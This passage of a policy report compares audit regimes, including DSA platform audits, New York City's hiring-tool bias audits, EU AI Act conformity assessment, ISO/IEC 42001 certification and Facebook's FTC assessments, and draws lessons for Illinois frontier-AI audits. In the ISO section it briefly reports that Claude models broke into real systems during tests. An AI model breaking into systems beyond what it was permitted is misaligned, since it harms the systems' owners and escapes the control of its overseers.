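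X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its conclusions on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 companies in both rounds, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The DSA allows this, and changing auditors can help independence, so the switch doesn't prove that X wanted a milder report. But BDO's report was milder, and all its conclusions on the duties it judged were positive or positive with comments.

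Illinois could have the same two problems. If its Attorney General began investigating a developer for skipping a weapons test, the auditor might decline to say whether the test took place. State guidance should prohibit such refusals. It should also require a developer that changes auditors to publish its reasons and a letter from the departing auditor. US listed companies that change accountants already have to disclose certain disagreements with the old firm and file a letter from it.

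### New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144 came into force in New York City in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote must have it independently audited for bias every year, post the results and notify candidates (DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates the percentage of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the percentage for the group with the highest selection rate to get an "impact ratio". If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool selects 400 men and 280 women, the selection rates are 40% and 28%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.70.

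Impact ratio for women = 28% ÷ 40% = 0.70

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can post a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, though it might face a discrimination lawsuit. According to Cunningham and Witt (2026), Illinois's human rights law has instead prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026, and employers must also give notice that they use AI.

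The ratio is only as accurate as the records behind it. If the software company left 200 rejected women out of the data, the women's selection rate would rise to 280 out of 800, or 35%, and the ratio to 0.875. The city's rules require the published summary to give the source of the data, but they don't require anyone to check that the data is complete.

The larger problem is finding out which employers should have had an audit. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators look for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

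These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, a company that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 50 needs an audit. Another company with the same software needs none if it shows the score to recruiters and says that it counts no more than the interview, even if its recruiters almost never interview anyone who scores below 50.

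An applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has one that the law doesn't cover, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Employers' discretion may also explain why nearly all the ratios they found were above 0.8, since an employer that sees a poor result before publication has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply and leave the audit unpublished.

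The city's enforcement didn't fill the gap. The New York State Comptroller audited how the responsible city department enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found 17 potential cases at the same companies (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026)). These cases were only potential because a careers page doesn't show how much weight recruiters give a score.

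The department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. Applicants can hardly complain about software they don't know about, and those who tried might have failed to reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never got through to it. The audit found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department promised to adopt most of the 13 recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

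Illinois has partly avoided the coverage problem for frontier developers because revenue and computing power are easier to check than the weight a recruiter gives a score, and because the state will publish a list of companies that have filed. But developers will still make similar decisions internally. If a developer decides that fine-tuning wasn't a "material change", it doesn't retest the model, so an auditor has no test record to examine. New York could require employers to file a dated explanation whenever they decide that the law doesn't cover a tool, and frontier developers should keep the same kind of record for every change they consider immaterial.

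### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale, to check that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data quality, logging and human oversight. For most systems in the Act's list of sensitive fields, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the developer does the assessment itself. Under Annex VI, it checks its own quality management system, technical documentation and development process, then signs a declaration that the system complies. These systems can therefore reach the market without any outside examination.

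The developer of a biometric system, such as software that identifies faces, must have it assessed by a notified body if the developer hasn't fully applied official EU standards or if none exist. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. A developer that has fully applied the standards may choose between using a notified body and assessing the system itself. For AI inside products such as medical devices, the developer follows the existing procedure for that product, which often involves a notified body.

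Under Annex VII, the notified body assessing a biometric system reviews the developer's quality management system and the technical documentation, can get access to the training and test data, and may run its own tests. If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years. It then carries out periodic audits to check that the developer still follows the quality management system. The developer must report planned changes that could affect compliance, and the notified body decides whether they require a new assessment. An auditor could use these reports to check whether a model in use is still the one the notified body approved.

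There are no results to judge yet because the EU has postponed the rules. After the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for the sensitive fields, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for products.

Conformity assessment also doesn't apply to general-purpose models as such. A developer could sell a chatbot across Europe without ever needing one, unless someone builds the model into a high-risk system. Vietnam has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which need conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and after significant changes, according to Cooley.

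Self-assessment is cheap and quick, and the developer usually knows its system better than anyone. Authorities can also use the signed declaration against the developer. But a company that misreads the rules will probably repeat the mistake when it checks itself. A frontier auditor could use the documents behind a self-assessment, but should give the developer's conclusion no more weight than any other statement from management.

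### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI work. The standard requires an organisation to assess risks, assign responsibilities, carry out internal audits and correct problems. A certification body first reviews the organisation's documents, then visits to check whether staff follow them. It returns every year and reassesses the whole system after three years.

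ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certification bodies, including what their auditors must know about AI and how the bodies should calculate the time an audit needs. These requirements make it harder for a body to sell a certificate after a brief visit by someone who has never worked with AI.

The certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe. Suppose a developer's procedure requires a committee to review each model's weapons test before release. The certifier looks at two of the year's eight releases, finds minutes of both meetings and issues the certificate. The committee might have approved a dangerous model at either meeting, since the developer decides how much risk is acceptable. The certifier wouldn't normally repeat the test or check that the score came from testing the released version. The certificate also covers only the activities in its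 stated scope, which may leave out models the developer uses internally.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The following year, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The standard doesn't cover whether a model will do such things, so the incidents don't show that the certifier was careless. A customer who took the certificate as evidence of how Claude behaves would have misunderstood it.

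Certification can still save a frontier auditor time. The certifier's working papers would show which procedures existed on a given date, who was responsible for them, and which faults the developer promised to correct. If a certifier recorded in 2027 that the approval form lacked a field for the model version, an auditor in 2028 would know to check that form first.

### The favourable reports on Facebook's privacy controls

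In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to get an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The company hired the accounting firm PwC, which concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively.

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz app on Facebook to collect data for the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica. About 270,000 people installed the app. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends, so Kogan obtained information on up to 87 million people. Facebook learned of the misuse from a newspaper in December 2015, but the full scale became public only in 2018.

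PwC's favourable report for February 2015 to February 2017 covered the month when Facebook found out about Cambridge Analytica's misuse of user data. The public copy is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook told PwC what had happened. Either PwC didn't know, and the assessment depended on Facebook to volunteer its own failures, or PwC knew and evidently didn't think that the misuse of tens of millions of people's data changed its conclusion.

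PwC's methods help explain the result. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains that such assessments could rest largely on management's assertions. Facebook also designed the programme that PwC assessed. An assessor who checked whether app developers, including Kogan, had accepted Facebook's terms would have found that they had. To find the misuse, the assessor would have had to check what developers did with the data afterwards.

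The FTC changed the rules in 2019, when it fined Facebook $5 billion. Under the new order, the assessor can't rely mainly on management's statements and must gather facts, take samples and run tests. The FTC must approve the assessor. Facebook must also document any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users and send the details to both the FTC and the assessor within 30 days. Illinois should copy this incident-reporting rule. The Act requires a frontier developer to report critical incidents to the state but not to its auditor, so the auditor might first learn of an incident from the news.

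### Are these audits box-ticking?

Critics often say that audits become box-ticking, in which auditors confirm that documents exist but don't check whether the safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits of frontier developers, worry that poor standards could turn these audits into a "checkbox exercise".

The platform audits provide some evidence for the charge. In the 2025 round, auditors gave 87% of platforms a positive conclusion on keeping the documents behind their risk assessments, but 32% on the assessments themselves. Most of the others received comments or no conclusion, and 5% were negative. Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether platforms had a documented process. Albert also found their recommendations vague. For example, three auditors advised platforms to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, without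 saying whether any existing feature should have had one.

Another sign is that auditors reached the same conclusion on a question that should have been debated. Platforms must give users a way to declare that a post is advertising, and DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors checked this at eight platforms popular with influencers. All eight passed, although the auditors seem to have understood the duty differently and applied different levels of rigour.

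Auditors found that 43% of platforms failed the duty to tell people promptly what happened to their reports. Box-ticking doesn't explain this, because the duty is specific and an auditor can compare the times of the report, the decision and the message. Auditors found many other ordinary failures to follow rules at some of the world's richest companies, including handling complaints late, not suspending users when the platforms' own policies required it, and leaving required figures out of public reports.

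Audits therefore do tend to become box-ticking when the duties are open-ended, but mostly not when they are specific. This is fairly good news for a frontier records audit, because much of it concerns specific facts, such as whether a test came before a launch and which version the testers used. The auditor would be more likely to tick boxes when deciding whether a risk assessment was "thorough" or a change was "material", especially if the developer had defined those words. A regulator could reduce this risk by defining them itself and requiring the auditor to examine real cases. It would also have to act on the results. Albert notes that the Commission's decisions rest on its own legal findings, and it is unclear how much the audits have contributed to them.

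Even a good audit might not make people safer. Scott and Jahangir caution that the DSA documents don't establish whether companies are keeping users safe. The fall in negative conclusions is therefore weak evidence of less harm. In Gujarat, by contrast, researchers measured pollution as well as examining the auditors' reports, and showed that pollution had fallen. No regulator of algorithms has run a comparable test.

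### Which evidence a frontier auditor could reuse

The DSA will soon cover a frontier developer's main product. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The first audit period starts four months after designation, and the report is due within a year after that. ChatGPT's auditor should therefore finish by about December 2027, a few weeks before the Illinois audit duty begins.

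An Illinois auditor could save work by using some of the DSA auditor's evidence. If the DSA auditor had tested whether OpenAI's logs recorded every change to ChatGPT's safety filters, the Illinois auditor could repeat a sample of those tests instead of starting again. The auditors would need OpenAI's permission to share working papers, and would have to check that the evidence covered the same product and dates. But the DSA auditor would have little reason to examine training runs or models that OpenAI uses only internally.

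| Regime | Could it share evidence? | What the frontier auditor could use | What would still need checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Yes, for a developer's own platform or chatbot | Logs of changes, content moderation records, tests of controls | Training runs, weapons tests, internal models |
| Local Law 144 | Hardly any | Data on how a hiring tool scored applicants | Almost everything, since the audit covers one use of one tool |
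| EU AI Act, notified body | Yes, if the model is part of the assessed system | Technical documentation, test results, reports of changes | Versions and uses outside the certificate |
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | Only the underlying records | Signed test reports and system logs | Whether the records are true, because no outsider has checked them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes, as background | Procedures, responsibilities, past faults and repairs | Whether staff followed the procedures for each release |
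| Facebook's 2011 order | No | Nothing reliable, because the reports leaned on management's statements | Everything |
| Facebook's 2019 order | Some, for Meta only | Incident files and tests of who could see users' data | Anything about the abilities or safety of Meta's models |
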